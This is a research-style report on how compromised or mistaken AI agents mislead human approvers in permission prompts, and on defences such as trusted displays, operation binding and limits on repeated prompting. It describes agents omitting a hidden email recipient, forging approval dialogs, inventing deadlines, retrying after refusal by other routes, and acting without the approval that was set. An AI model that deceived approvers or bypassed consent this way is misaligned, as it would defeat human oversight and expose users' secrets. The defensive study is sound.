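# Social engineering of the human approver in AI agent permission prompts, and what session-scoped consent changes

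## How an AI agent asks a person for access to a secret

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser, a command shell or an email service. Many of these tools need a secret to be useful. A secret is a password, key, token or other credential that gives whoever uses it someone's authority. Most agent products therefore require a person to approve at least some actions. The agent stops and shows a permission prompt, and the person reading it, called the approver, accepts or refuses.

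Social engineering means getting access by misleading a person instead of defeating a technical barrier. Permission prompts make the approver a new target. An attacker who cannot take a secret directly can try to influence the wording, timing or context of the agent's request so that the approver says yes.

An approval creates a grant, which is authority with a scope, a duration and a number of uses. Under per-use consent, the grant covers one use of a secret, and the next use needs a new prompt. Session-scoped consent covers named access for one session, which lasts from the start of an agent's run until the agent finishes, times out or the user closes it. A standing grant outlives the session and covers repeated uses. The type of grant strongly affects how much an attacker gains from one mistaken approval.

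### A software release, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to publish a new version of a software library they maintain. The agent reads the project's files, runs the tests and builds the package. It then has to upload the package to the public registry where other people get it, and the registry accepts uploads only with a deployment token.

The agent's language model proposes an action by producing a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments (here, an upload command for the shell). Before anything runs, the software around the model checks the call against rules.

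Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, checks for a matching "deny" rule, then an "ask" rule, then an "allow" rule, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so instructions or other text that sways the model can change what it attempts but not what the software permits.

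Not every action leads to a prompt. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, searches and reads files without asking but needs explicit approval for tools that can modify the system because, according to GitHub, a shell command can do anything the user's own account can do, including pushing code and making network requests. OpenAI's Codex runs commands freely inside a sandbox, an environment that limits writing and network access, and asks when an action has to leave it. In the release example, the agent would read without asking under either arrangement and stop at the upload. By then it may have read a good deal of text that the developer has never seen.

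Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed the field in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that in most products the approver judges a single command or tool call. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows a short description, the command itself and a list of answers. The token may not appear in the prompt, because an upload command can pick it up from wherever the developer stored it. A developer who approves the upload also approves the use of the token, even if they don't realize it.

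The agent's attempt to get access can continue after the developer refuses. If the developer attaches a comment to the "no", Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent keeps working. A "no" without a comment stops the turn if the prompt came from the main conversation.

If the person says yes, the software creates a grant and the upload runs. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for letting agents use secrets without holding them, would have the grant specify the type of action, the secret, the constraints on the action, who may redeem the grant, who may receive any secret it releases, when it expires and how many times it can be used. For the package release, the grant could allow one upload of this package to this registry within the next few minutes. Current products usually record something looser, such as a pattern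 of commands and a duration.

### Why secrets need more care than most permissions

If the developer wrongly lets the agent edit a source file, version control can usually restore the old one. Disclosing a secret can't be undone this way. Once the owner notices the leak, they can revoke the token to stop further use, but that doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it. Anyone who copies the deployment token can publish releases under the developer's name, and people who trust the library may install them.

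Yu and colleagues call material "authority-bearing" at a service if holding it, or something derived from it that the service accepts, lets someone perform operations under the authority of the party that enrolled it. "Reusable authority" is the ability to cause more than one such operation. Typical agent software hands over reusable authority to permit a single action. For example, to let the agent upload once, it places a token that works indefinitely inside the agent's running environment. Yu and colleagues call this "authorization by exposure". An attacker who controls the agent for a minute can take the token and keep access until somebody revokes it.

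Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages that extend what an agent can do) that found exploitable and persistent credential leakage in 520 of them, about 3%. The audit covered software flaws, not approvers' decisions. Some product rules address the same risk on a smaller scale. For example, Claude Code in manual mode asks before running a process-listing command that could print environment variables, where tokens are often kept.

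An agent can also use a secret without seeing it. A credential broker, software that holds secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf, can perform the upload without showing the agent the token. The approver's decision still matters, since a harmful upload needs only one use of the token.

### The attacker

Attackers usually manipulate the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that it follows the text as an instruction. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Yu and colleagues list retrieved documents, tool outputs and the agent's stored memory as possible sources of injected instructions. In the release example, possible sources include a dependency's documentation and a build tool's output.

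Throughout, the assumed attacker can influence the agent or what it reads, and may be able to choose every action the agent proposes. The attacker does not have the deployment token and does not control the developer's device or the software that checks the rules. The attacker can get the token used only if the developer approves.

This is close to the adversary that Yu and colleagues define, who controls the agent and the network and can ask the user to approve any operation. The adversary wins by extracting the secret or by causing an operation that the user did not explicitly authorise. An upload that the developer was talked into approving counts as authorised, so the guarantee doesn't cover persuasion. That limit is reasonable because a cryptographic protocol can't check whether a decision was wise.

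Other research on agent permissions has a similar gap. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions. Six state no threat model. Ten of the other fifteen treat the agent as benign but fallible, liable to prompt injection or hallucination (made-up output). Michael and Roesner sort the attacker's targets into two kinds, data theft and interference with the agent's task, and have no separate category for the approver's judgement.

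Including hallucination also helps the approver, because an agent can request the token for a bad reason even when no attacker is involved, and the resulting prompt may look identical to one an attacker caused.

### Three ways an approval can fail

A harmful upload can follow a yes from the developer in three different ways.

The developer may be persuaded to approve an upload to an unfamiliar registry, even though the prompt shows the upload accurately, because the explanation around it seems plausible or the timing seems right.

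The prompt may misstate the action. For example, it may describe a routine upload to the usual registry when the command sends the package, or the token, somewhere else. The developer's decision to approve the request would have been sound if the description had been true.

The action may also change after approval. For example, the developer approves an upload, but the destination or package changes before the software runs it.

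Persuasion and misstatement are social engineering, because both give the approver a wrong belief about what approval will do or whether it is justified. A change after approval is a software fault, because the approver understood the request and judged it correctly, and reading it more carefully would not have helped.

Yu and colleagues treat faithful display and exact execution as separate conditions, which is a good reason to distinguish the corresponding failures. The display condition requires software inside the user's trusted device to show every field of the operation. The execution condition requires the approved operation to fully determine what runs, so that the agent cannot supply a new destination afterwards. Checking that the action carried out is exactly the action approved is called operation binding. A system with perfect operation binding can still execute an action that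 the approver misunderstood. Meeting both conditions prevents misstatement and later changes, but it does not prevent the approver from being persuaded.

Persuasion and misstatement are harder to separate in practice, because a prompt can show the true command in a form that the approver can't interpret. Wang and colleagues note that raw command text lets technical users judge a request but typically does not help others. Someone who cannot read the command effectively has only the plain-language description beside it to rely on.

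### What current products offer

AI agents now commonly ask for approval at the moment of action. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15 of them. Sixteen let users configure boundaries, such as which folders or networks the agent can reach, and 14 let users or administrators write policy rules. These counts come from public documentation, engineering blogs, system descriptions and incident reports. Wang and colleagues ran no user study, so they did not measure how well people use these controls.

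Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trace the design to conventional systems, including smartphones, where an app asks for a resource such as location when it needs it. They argue that this works for apps that need only a few resources but suits agents poorly, since one request to an agent can require several pieces of the user's data. More prompts can cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have answered so many.

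Products respond by offering answers that last longer than one action. Wang and colleagues found that the most common format in production is a yes or no with memory, which lets the approver keep the choice for the session or permanently. A few products offer other formats. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver edit an action's parameters before accepting it. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* separates how much an approval covers in the code editor VS Code (an exact command, every command with the same opening, or all terminal commands) from how long it lasts. According to OpenAI (2026), Codex lets the approver allow a single action or that type of action for the session.

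| Product | Single-action approval | Longer approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | File edits: until the session ends. Shell commands: future sessions in the same repository | Anthropic |
| Codex | Yes | That type of action, for the session | OpenAI |
| Copilot CLI | Yes | The named tool, for the rest of the running session | GitHub |
| VS Code | Yes | This session, this workspace, or always | Microsoft |
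| Claude chatbot | "Needs approval" setting | "Always allow" setting | Michael and Roesner |
| ChatGPT chat mode | Every action under a permission policy | None found | Michael and Roesner |

Similar-looking answers can last for different lengths of time. Wang and colleagues class Claude Code's "always allow" as a per-session approval, but according to Anthropic's documentation, its duration depends on the action. Permission to edit files ends with the session, while a "don't ask again" answer for a shell command carries over to later sessions. In the release example, the broader answer could let a future session run an upload without asking. Claude Code limits this by offering a longer approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

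A product with approval prompts may also act without showing one. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, acting as the approvers. The Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controlled a remote browser for which they could set no permissions, and it went into Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had chosen "Needs approval" for that action. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

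Some of these decisions go to an automated approver, a model that decides in the person's place. Codex has an optional Auto-review mode that sends the planned action and recent context to a second model. That model can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if it judges that the user has given enough authorisation. Michael and Roesner found that the mode was off by default. Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. This is too strong for individual actions, though it may hold for each product as a whole, since every one they examined has some human control. When a model can approve actions, a developer who has seen the agent ask before one upload can't infer that it will ask before the next.

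## Who writes the text that the approver reads

In a narrated request, the agent's language model writes the description of the action, so the developer in the release example judges that description instead of the upload. An attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection can also steer what it writes, and so choose the evidence the developer uses to decide. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) reports that researchers have already shown that attackers can forge approval dialogs in coding assistants.

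The alternative is a trusted display, where software the agent can't alter builds the prompt from the pending action itself. Sending the prompt to a different device isn't enough on its own. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an approval prompt that arrives on the user's phone. The agent can't press the button there, but the user is still approving the agent's description of the action.

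Some products, including Claude Code, show a description together with the command. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) asks whether such agent-written descriptions faithfully disclose what the approver is allowing. Wang tests this by automatically comparing the descriptions with the commands, not with people.

### A report with a hidden recipient

Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent that an attacker has compromised to email a report to the user's boss. The agent prepares the email but adds the attacker's address as a blind copy. Its description of the email contains nothing false but leaves out the blind copy, and that omission is enough to deceive the user.

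In the trusted version, the tool call goes to a gateway, software on a separate machine that carries out actions for the agent. The gateway builds an approval card from the call. The card's title lists both addresses, a warning line shows that there are two recipients, and the agent's description appears in a box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers. All 15 approved the action when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the trusted card. One approved because the description matched the user's request exactly, then refused because the card listed a second recipient the user had never asked for.

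Both decisions were reasonable given what the model could see. Reading the description more carefully would not have helped, since an honest agent sending an honest email could have written the same text. Some other descriptions in the test matched each other exactly, including one pair in which one described an attack and the other a harmless action. No approver, human or model, could have told those two apart, so stopping the attack would have meant refusing the harmless request too.

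### How much a trusted display helps

For a larger test, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary agent tasks with prompt injections. They replayed 609 of these pairs, and each time the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while requesting the attacker's action. A simulated approver compared the display with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% of the time when it saw the trusted card. The attacks in that 3% were all actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking anyone.

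This simulated approver notices every difference between the card and the correct action, and Kodathala and colleagues treat its performance as an upper bound. They also built a less reliable approver that reads only the most prominent fields and sometimes misses a difference. For example, they assumed it would overlook a changed name in an email address 20% of the time. Separate scripted attacks that relied on false descriptions succeeded every time with a narrated request and 10% of the time with the trusted card.

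Kodathala and colleagues showed 23 attacks and 11 harmless near misses to 15 language models from nine vendors. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they worked from the agent's description and 98% when they had the trusted card. Every model improved with the card, and the worst model using it caught far more attacks (90%) than the best model using the description (52%).

When models read the description, their ability to catch an attack depended on what the agent happened to reveal. They caught 96% of attacks that used a lookalike web address, because the description repeated the address, but they caught none of the hidden recipients. The card was weakest when the attacker had replaced a value with another plausible one. Models accepted 12% of those requests even though the card showed all the information.

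The card also led the models to refuse more harmless requests. They refused 16% of them when they read the card and none when they read the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The researchers had replaced the bodies of messages and uploads with placeholder text, which the card displayed and the description did not. The models cited the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw does not explain why the models caught more attacks with the card, because they would still have caught 92% if every attack they refused by citing the placeholder counted as a miss. Even so, a more detailed display gives the approver more to object to, including details that don't matter.

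These comparisons tested the agent's description, shown without the command, against a full trusted card. Products that show the real command next to the agent's description fall somewhere between the two, so switching them to a trusted display may help less. Kodathala and colleagues did not test any of the proprietary coding agents.

### Consent Integrity

The problem is older than AI agents. Someone who signs an electronic document sees a version of it on a screen, but the signature covers the underlying data. If the software shows one contract and signs another, the signature is valid but the person never agreed to what it covers. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the display to match the signed content. Banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys) apply this by sending the transaction details to a trusted screen, bypassing software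 that an attacker could tamper with.

Weng adapts this principle to agent approvals under the name Consent Integrity. The definition has four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | In the package release |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | Trusted software describes the action from the action itself, never from the agent's account of it | The prompt comes from the upload command |
| Faithfulness | The description includes the security-relevant facts, even if the command hides them behind an encoding | The prompt names the registry and discloses that the command reads the deployment token |
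| Trusted path | The agent cannot draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it | Only the developer can say yes |
| Binding to execution | Nothing runs under the approval except the action that the prompt showed | The agent cannot switch to another registry afterwards |

The second condition protects secrets more than the others do. Weng's list of security-relevant facts includes whether an action reads credentials, sends data over the network (and to what destination), runs code fetched from the network, deletes anything irreversibly, gains extra privileges or writes files outside the agent's workspace. The fourth condition is operation binding.

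Weng gives two reasons why agents are a harder case than wallets. First, the component that draws a wallet's screen is trustworthy, but the component that normally explains an agent's action is the one under attack. Second, a wallet transaction consists of a few meaningful values, such as a payee and an amount, while an agent's action may be a low-level operation that people can't read. The trusted software then has to work out what the action means without the agent's help.

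No program can work this out for every action. A compiled program, for example, may do almost anything when it runs. Weng therefore gives a second, achievable definition that depends on the analyzer, the component that decodes actions. The prompt must show every security-relevant fact that the analyzer can reliably extract, and must mark as uninspectable or high-risk anything the analyzer can't classify. The other three conditions stay the same. The definition aims to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which a security-relevant action runs after approval although the prompt neither showed the relevant fact nor flagged the action.

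The second definition allows the software to report that it can't interpret an action. This avoids misleading the approver, but it can leave them relying on the agent's description again.

### The trade-off in the trust list

Weng tested a prototype of about 500 lines of Python that analyses commands, writes the display and enforces operation binding. Weng assumed the rest of the system, including the trusted path and the interception of every action before it happens. An agent that got around the interception could act without any prompt.

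The first test used GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, which Weng expanded into 1,330 commands. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and passed the other 10.0% without a warning. It named a specific danger for 405 of the flagged commands and marked the other 792 as uninspectable, so for most of them the approver would see a warning but not learn what the danger was.

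All the silent passes went through programs on the prototype's trust list. Actions by these programs can proceed without a prompt if the analyzer finds nothing dangerous in them. More than half of the silent passes were writes to temporary directories that the prototype classified as harmless.

Weng then ran the prototype on 28,798 examples of normal use from tldr-pages, a community guide to command-line tools. The prototype marked 87.0% as uninspectable, nearly always because the program was not on the trust list, and let only 4.1% through without a prompt. A shorter list would reduce silent passes but interrupt the approver with more ordinary commands. Weng says a better analyzer can improve this balance, and one round of changes cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%. But according to Weng, software that only examines commands before they run can't eliminate the trade-off.

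The 87.0% probably overstates how often a working developer would see such a prompt. The guide covers 6,503 tools and the test counted each example once, but most developers use a small number of tools repeatedly. Adding those tools to the list would remove many of the prompts, but an attacker could abuse any program added.

Actions with a fixed structure are easier to display than shell commands. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a trusted display for agents that operate a web browser. A browser agent often describes a button by its label, which the website controls and can word misleadingly. Their software instead reads the destination, recipient, amount or file from the form the browser is about to submit, and shows it in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter it.

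Irshad and colleagues tested 24 scenarios with a simulated approver. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without their system, depending on the language model, and never with it. The browser completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The system also includes other protections, such as operation binding, so the display alone may not account for the drop in successful attacks.

If an agent asks to use a secret, such as a deployment token, for one named operation at one named registry, trusted software can fill in the fields of the request. If the agent asks to run a script that uses the token, the analyzer would have to work out what the script does. Designers can therefore improve the display by changing what the agent can ask for.

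### Text from the agent inside a trusted display

A display built from the real action still contains text that the agent chose, such as file names, message bodies, payment references and, in some systems, the names of the fields. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require that trusted code produce everything on a trusted display except one clearly labelled region for the agent's explanation, and that two different actions never produce the same display.

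They describe several ways an agent can exploit a display that doesn't meet these demands. It can use invisible characters to push the harmful part of a value out of view, give a field a name that looks like one of the system's own labels, or rely on the display to leave out an important detail.

Kodathala and colleagues found all three weaknesses in the form-based prompts of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol's software toolkit passed on the message meant for the approver unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both payments went through after the approver accepted. The protocol's specification already tells developers to handle sensitive requests another way, so these results support following that advice but don't show that every product using the protocol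 is flawed.

The countermeasures are mostly simple. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that puts values in quotation marks, makes invisible characters visible, shortens long values with a warning, keeps the agent's field names in a separate section and lists every recipient in the title. Of the ten agent toolkits and products they audited, only OpenClaw, an open-source agent, came with a card that reveals invisible characters and limits length. The toolkits that pass on structured arguments left the display to the developers who build products with them.

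Showing only the most important fields is not enough. Payment systems have traditionally asked people to confirm a payee and an amount. When Kodathala and colleagues limited their card to those two fields, 20% of attacks got past the simulated approver that reads prominent fields, compared with 6% for the full card. The agent described its actions honestly in this test, but the short card omitted the email's subject, its body and any extra recipient, which let the attacks through.

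### The agent's stated reason

A permission prompt may also include a free-text field in which the agent gives its reason for the request. This can help the approver, because a command shows what will happen but not why. For example, a developer may see an upload to a test registry and not know whether it belongs to the release. If the stated reason is to test the package before publishing it, the developer can judge whether that makes sense. The reason can also expose an honest mistake. If the agent says it is publishing a test version but its command points to the public registry, the developer can see the mismatch.

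A dishonest agent can use the same field to give whatever reason would persuade the approver to say yes. Trusted software can check a stated destination against the command, but it has no comparable way to check a stated reason. The rest of the prompt may be accurate, which can make the reason seem more credible than it is.

Designers can label the field as untrusted, collapse it so that the approver has to open it, or remove it. Weng's design labels the field, and Kodathala and colleagues' gateway both labels it and collapses it by default.

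The evidence on removing the agent's text from the prompt is mixed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver that believes the agent's text whenever the prompt shows it. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time with either the trusted card or a narrated request, but only 5% of the time when they removed the agent's text. For the language models, removing the text changed at most two of 34 decisions per model, so they seem to have relied on the trusted fields when they had them.

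The case for removal therefore depends on how many people behave like the simulated trusting user, which none of these experiments measured. Kodathala and colleagues' formal proof for their gateway relies on a similar assumption. It shows that an action runs only if the user approved it, provided that the user decides from the trusted fields and not from the explanation. When they dropped this assumption, their proof software found an attack in which the user approves a payment because of a false explanation.

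Some of the context that an agent's honest reason would give the approver can come from other sources. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed a prompt that repeats the user's original instruction word for word, so that the approver can compare it with the agent's request. Irshad and colleagues track whether values such as a recipient came from the user's instruction or from a web page. Neither method requires the approver to believe the agent, as long as trusted software recorded the user's instruction. Otherwise, the agent could lie about what the user asked for.

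Collapsing the agent's reason seems the best default for requests that involve a secret. The approver sees the secret, the destination and the operation first, and can still open the reason if the request is unclear. Removing it is safer if trusted software can supply enough context by itself. Only labeling the reason is the weakest option, because the persuasive text stays in full view and the approver has to discount it.

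### What people notice

The simulations and the language models can't show how often people fall for a false description. The researchers chose the simulated approvers' error rates, and a language model's decisions are not evidence of whether a tired developer reads the second line of a card, notices an unfamiliar registry or believes a plausible reason. One finding still applies to people, since nobody can find the hidden recipient in a description that leaves it out.

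Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied whether people notice when a compromised agent deceives them. They recruited 303 people online, and each completed three tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers set the agent up to misbehave in every task. For example, a hidden note in a résumé changed how the agent ranked the candidates. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

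Few participants noticed anything wrong. The rate was 8.6% among those who saw a general notice at the start, 20.0% among those who saw a reminder beside every response, and 25.0% among those interrupted by an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. These figures are generous because they include people who answered "unsure". Li and colleagues report that only 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although they give this figure for all participants in one place and for the general-notice group in another.

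The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. It describes three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results list 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% follows from the second set, and the first would give about 18%. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower percentages may be shares of tasks rather than people. Most participants did not notice an attack on any of these readings, but the exact rates are uncertain.

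Technical experience did not help. Among people who saw only the general notice, 6.8% of those with advanced technical expertise noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others. The interrupting alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's work being easier to check in the search task. If they are right, a display that puts both recipients in the title should help by making the check easy.

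This support is indirect, because Li and colleagues did not have participants accept or refuse permission prompts, or compare an agent's description with a trusted display. Another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), did involve permission decisions, but all its participants saw the same descriptions of the agent's actions.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them malicious, using one of four displays. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. People who also saw the exact arguments, such as the real recipient and file, approved 43.3%. They still approved 90.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 91.7% for people who saw only the description. Their median decision time was about 23 seconds, compared with 16.

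The difference is in the direction that the simulations and the language models suggest, but it is much smaller and less certain. Only 20 people used each display, Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they give no margin of error for this comparison. Their short description was also a standard prompt, not a lie written by a compromised agent, so the result is more about missing detail than deception. People who saw the exact arguments still approved more than two in five malicious requests. In many of those requests, the tool, the recipient and the file name all looked acceptable, and the problem was what the agent had put into the file several steps earlier.

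## Repeated and badly timed requests

Each volunteer in Hossain and colleagues' experiment answered 12 requests. A developer using a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Frequent permission prompts cause approval fatigue through habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. Repetition also gives an attacker more chances to get a yes, even if the developer reads the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first.

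### How attention falls during a session

Anthropic measured habituation in 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

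The drop is consistent with habituation, but it may have other causes. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. The testers also worked in a study environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic published the result to support a product change that made an automated approver the default in Claude Code on several plans. The approver model blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

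Habituation explains only part of the testers' failure, because about five in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

Approval rates from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so even a careful approver would accept nearly all of them. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, which suggests they read some requests. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates can't be attributed to attention alone.

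People can still distinguish necessary actions from overreach when they answer a moderate number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent and answered a prompt for each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task. Participants approved these 40.3% of the time (96 of 238 decisions), compared with 94.1% for actions the task required. Their answers also varied by action, which would not have happened if they had stopped reading the prompts. For example, 88.2% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that they were travelling. However, the study had no attacker, and its prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a shell command.

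Hossain and colleagues cite three studies of older kinds of prompts that support the same conclusion. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people notice and understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effectiveness of security warnings depends strongly on their design.

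The consent-dialog finding suggests that habituation can carry over between products. A developer may treat an agent's first prompt as routine because it looks like hundreds of others they have clicked through. The warning research is more encouraging because it implies that people don't ignore every interruption and that designers can influence how they respond. None of the three studies provides a rate that applies to agents, because the settings differ. An installation screen, for instance, appears once, before the app does anything, while an agent's prompts arrive throughout the work.

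### More chances at the same level of attention

Suppose an approver wrongly accepts each bad request with probability q, and each decision is independent of the others. The approver refuses a given request with probability 1 − q, and refuses all of k requests with probability (1 − q)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a single request succeeds with probability q = 0.10, at least one of ten succeeds with probability 0.65. The probability rises even though the approver is just as careful, because the attacker needs only one approval.

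| Chance of wrongly accepting one request (q) | 1 request | 3 requests | 10 requests | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Independence is a strong assumption, and real decisions can depart from it in either direction. If half of approvers never accept a bad request and the other half accept one in five, the average acceptance rate is still 0.10, but an attacker who sends ten requests to one approver gets at least one accepted only 45% of the time. Someone who has just refused an upload to an unfamiliar registry will probably also refuse an identical request a minute later.

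Habituation has the opposite effect. If q starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.02 with each prompt, the chance that at least one of ten bad requests succeeds is 0.88, compared with 0.65 if q stays at 0.10. The agent can also change its request after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary they had tried to set. No attacker was involved, but an agent under an attacker's control could do this deliberately.

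Repetition matters most against careful approvers. Anthropic's testers accepted the dangerous command about 86% of the time, so an attacker would rarely need a second attempt against people like them. But an attacker has good reason to keep asking an approver who catches nine bad requests out of ten.

An attacker can combine the two effects without repeating a harmful request. Ordinary work already produces a long run of harmless prompts, which the developer rightly approves. When a single harmful request arrives late in the session, the developer is used to saying yes.

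### Why approval is the easy answer

An agent's prompt usually interrupts whatever the approver is doing. In the release example, the developer may have turned to other work while the agent ran the tests. To judge the upload, they have to remember what they asked for, work out what the agent has done since and read the command. Pressing "yes" takes a second and lets them return to their work.

Refusing often takes more effort than approving, because the person may then have to do the work themselves. That effort is immediate and certain, while the harm from a bad approval is unlikely and comes later.

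Suppose the developer believes that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that repairing the damage would take 40 hours. The expected loss from approving a request is then 2.4 minutes. If publishing the package by hand would take ten minutes, approving is the sensible choice for a developer who knows nothing else about the request. Reading the prompt takes only a few seconds, so it could still be worthwhile. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the expected loss falls to about 14 seconds, and even reading may seem like a poor use of time. Inattention can therefore be reasonable when prompts are nearly always safe. It stops being reasonable once an attacker is involved, because the developer's estimate is based on ordinary requests, while the attacker chooses when to make a harmful one.

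A deadline makes a request harder to refuse and leaves less time to check it. The deadline may be real, such as a release due that afternoon, or the agent may invent one in the reason it gives for the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any product that treats a long record of approvals as evidence of what the user wants.

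Designers can make refusal less disruptive. An agent could set the upload aside and continue with other parts of the task while the developer decides. A request that nobody answers should expire as a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts could show whether an action is reversible, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation if it isn't. Irreversible actions include disclosing a secret, but not most file edits. If the extra step appeared on every request, people would soon get used to it too.

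### When people stop answering prompts

Some people deal with too many prompts by turning them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 17% involved leaked secrets.

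Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything without asking. In 31, the user saw an uninformative prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The two groups add up to 111, so at least six reports belong to both.

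These numbers don't measure how often approvers fail, because people seldom report a prompt that worked, and 205 of the 290 reports came from GitHub issue pages. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and reviewed its output. The 80 cases of automatic approval weren't social engineering of an approver in the usual sense, since nobody was reading a request when the harm occurred.

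Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They also describe a second effect of approval fatigue, in which users disable the sandbox altogether after agents repeatedly ask to rerun a blocked command outside it.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that users commonly turn off or reduce permission prompts. 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written their own rule to allow shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter, such as Python, which can run almost anything.

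Fatigue can lead people to replace per-use consent with a standing grant. The developer in the release example might intend to approve each use of the deployment token individually, get tired of approving test commands, and allow all shell commands from then on. The attacker then doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the next upload runs without a prompt.

### Login prompts as a precedent

The closest precedent is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. One common version sends a notification to the person's phone, and they tap "approve". An attacker who has stolen the password can make repeated login attempts, each of which sends another notification.

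CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, says that attackers can generate hundreds of these prompts in a short time. A user may accept one by accident, give in to stop the notifications, or assume that one of the requests is genuine. Timing adds to the pressure, and ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* says that attackers often send the notifications at unsociable hours.

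CISA recommends number matching for organisations that can't yet adopt stronger methods. The login screen displays a number, and the user must type it into the phone app to approve the login. Someone who isn't logging in doesn't see the number, so they can't approve an attacker's login by reflex. Each request has its own number, so sending more notifications doesn't help the attacker. Microsoft later required number matching for all notifications from its Authenticator app.

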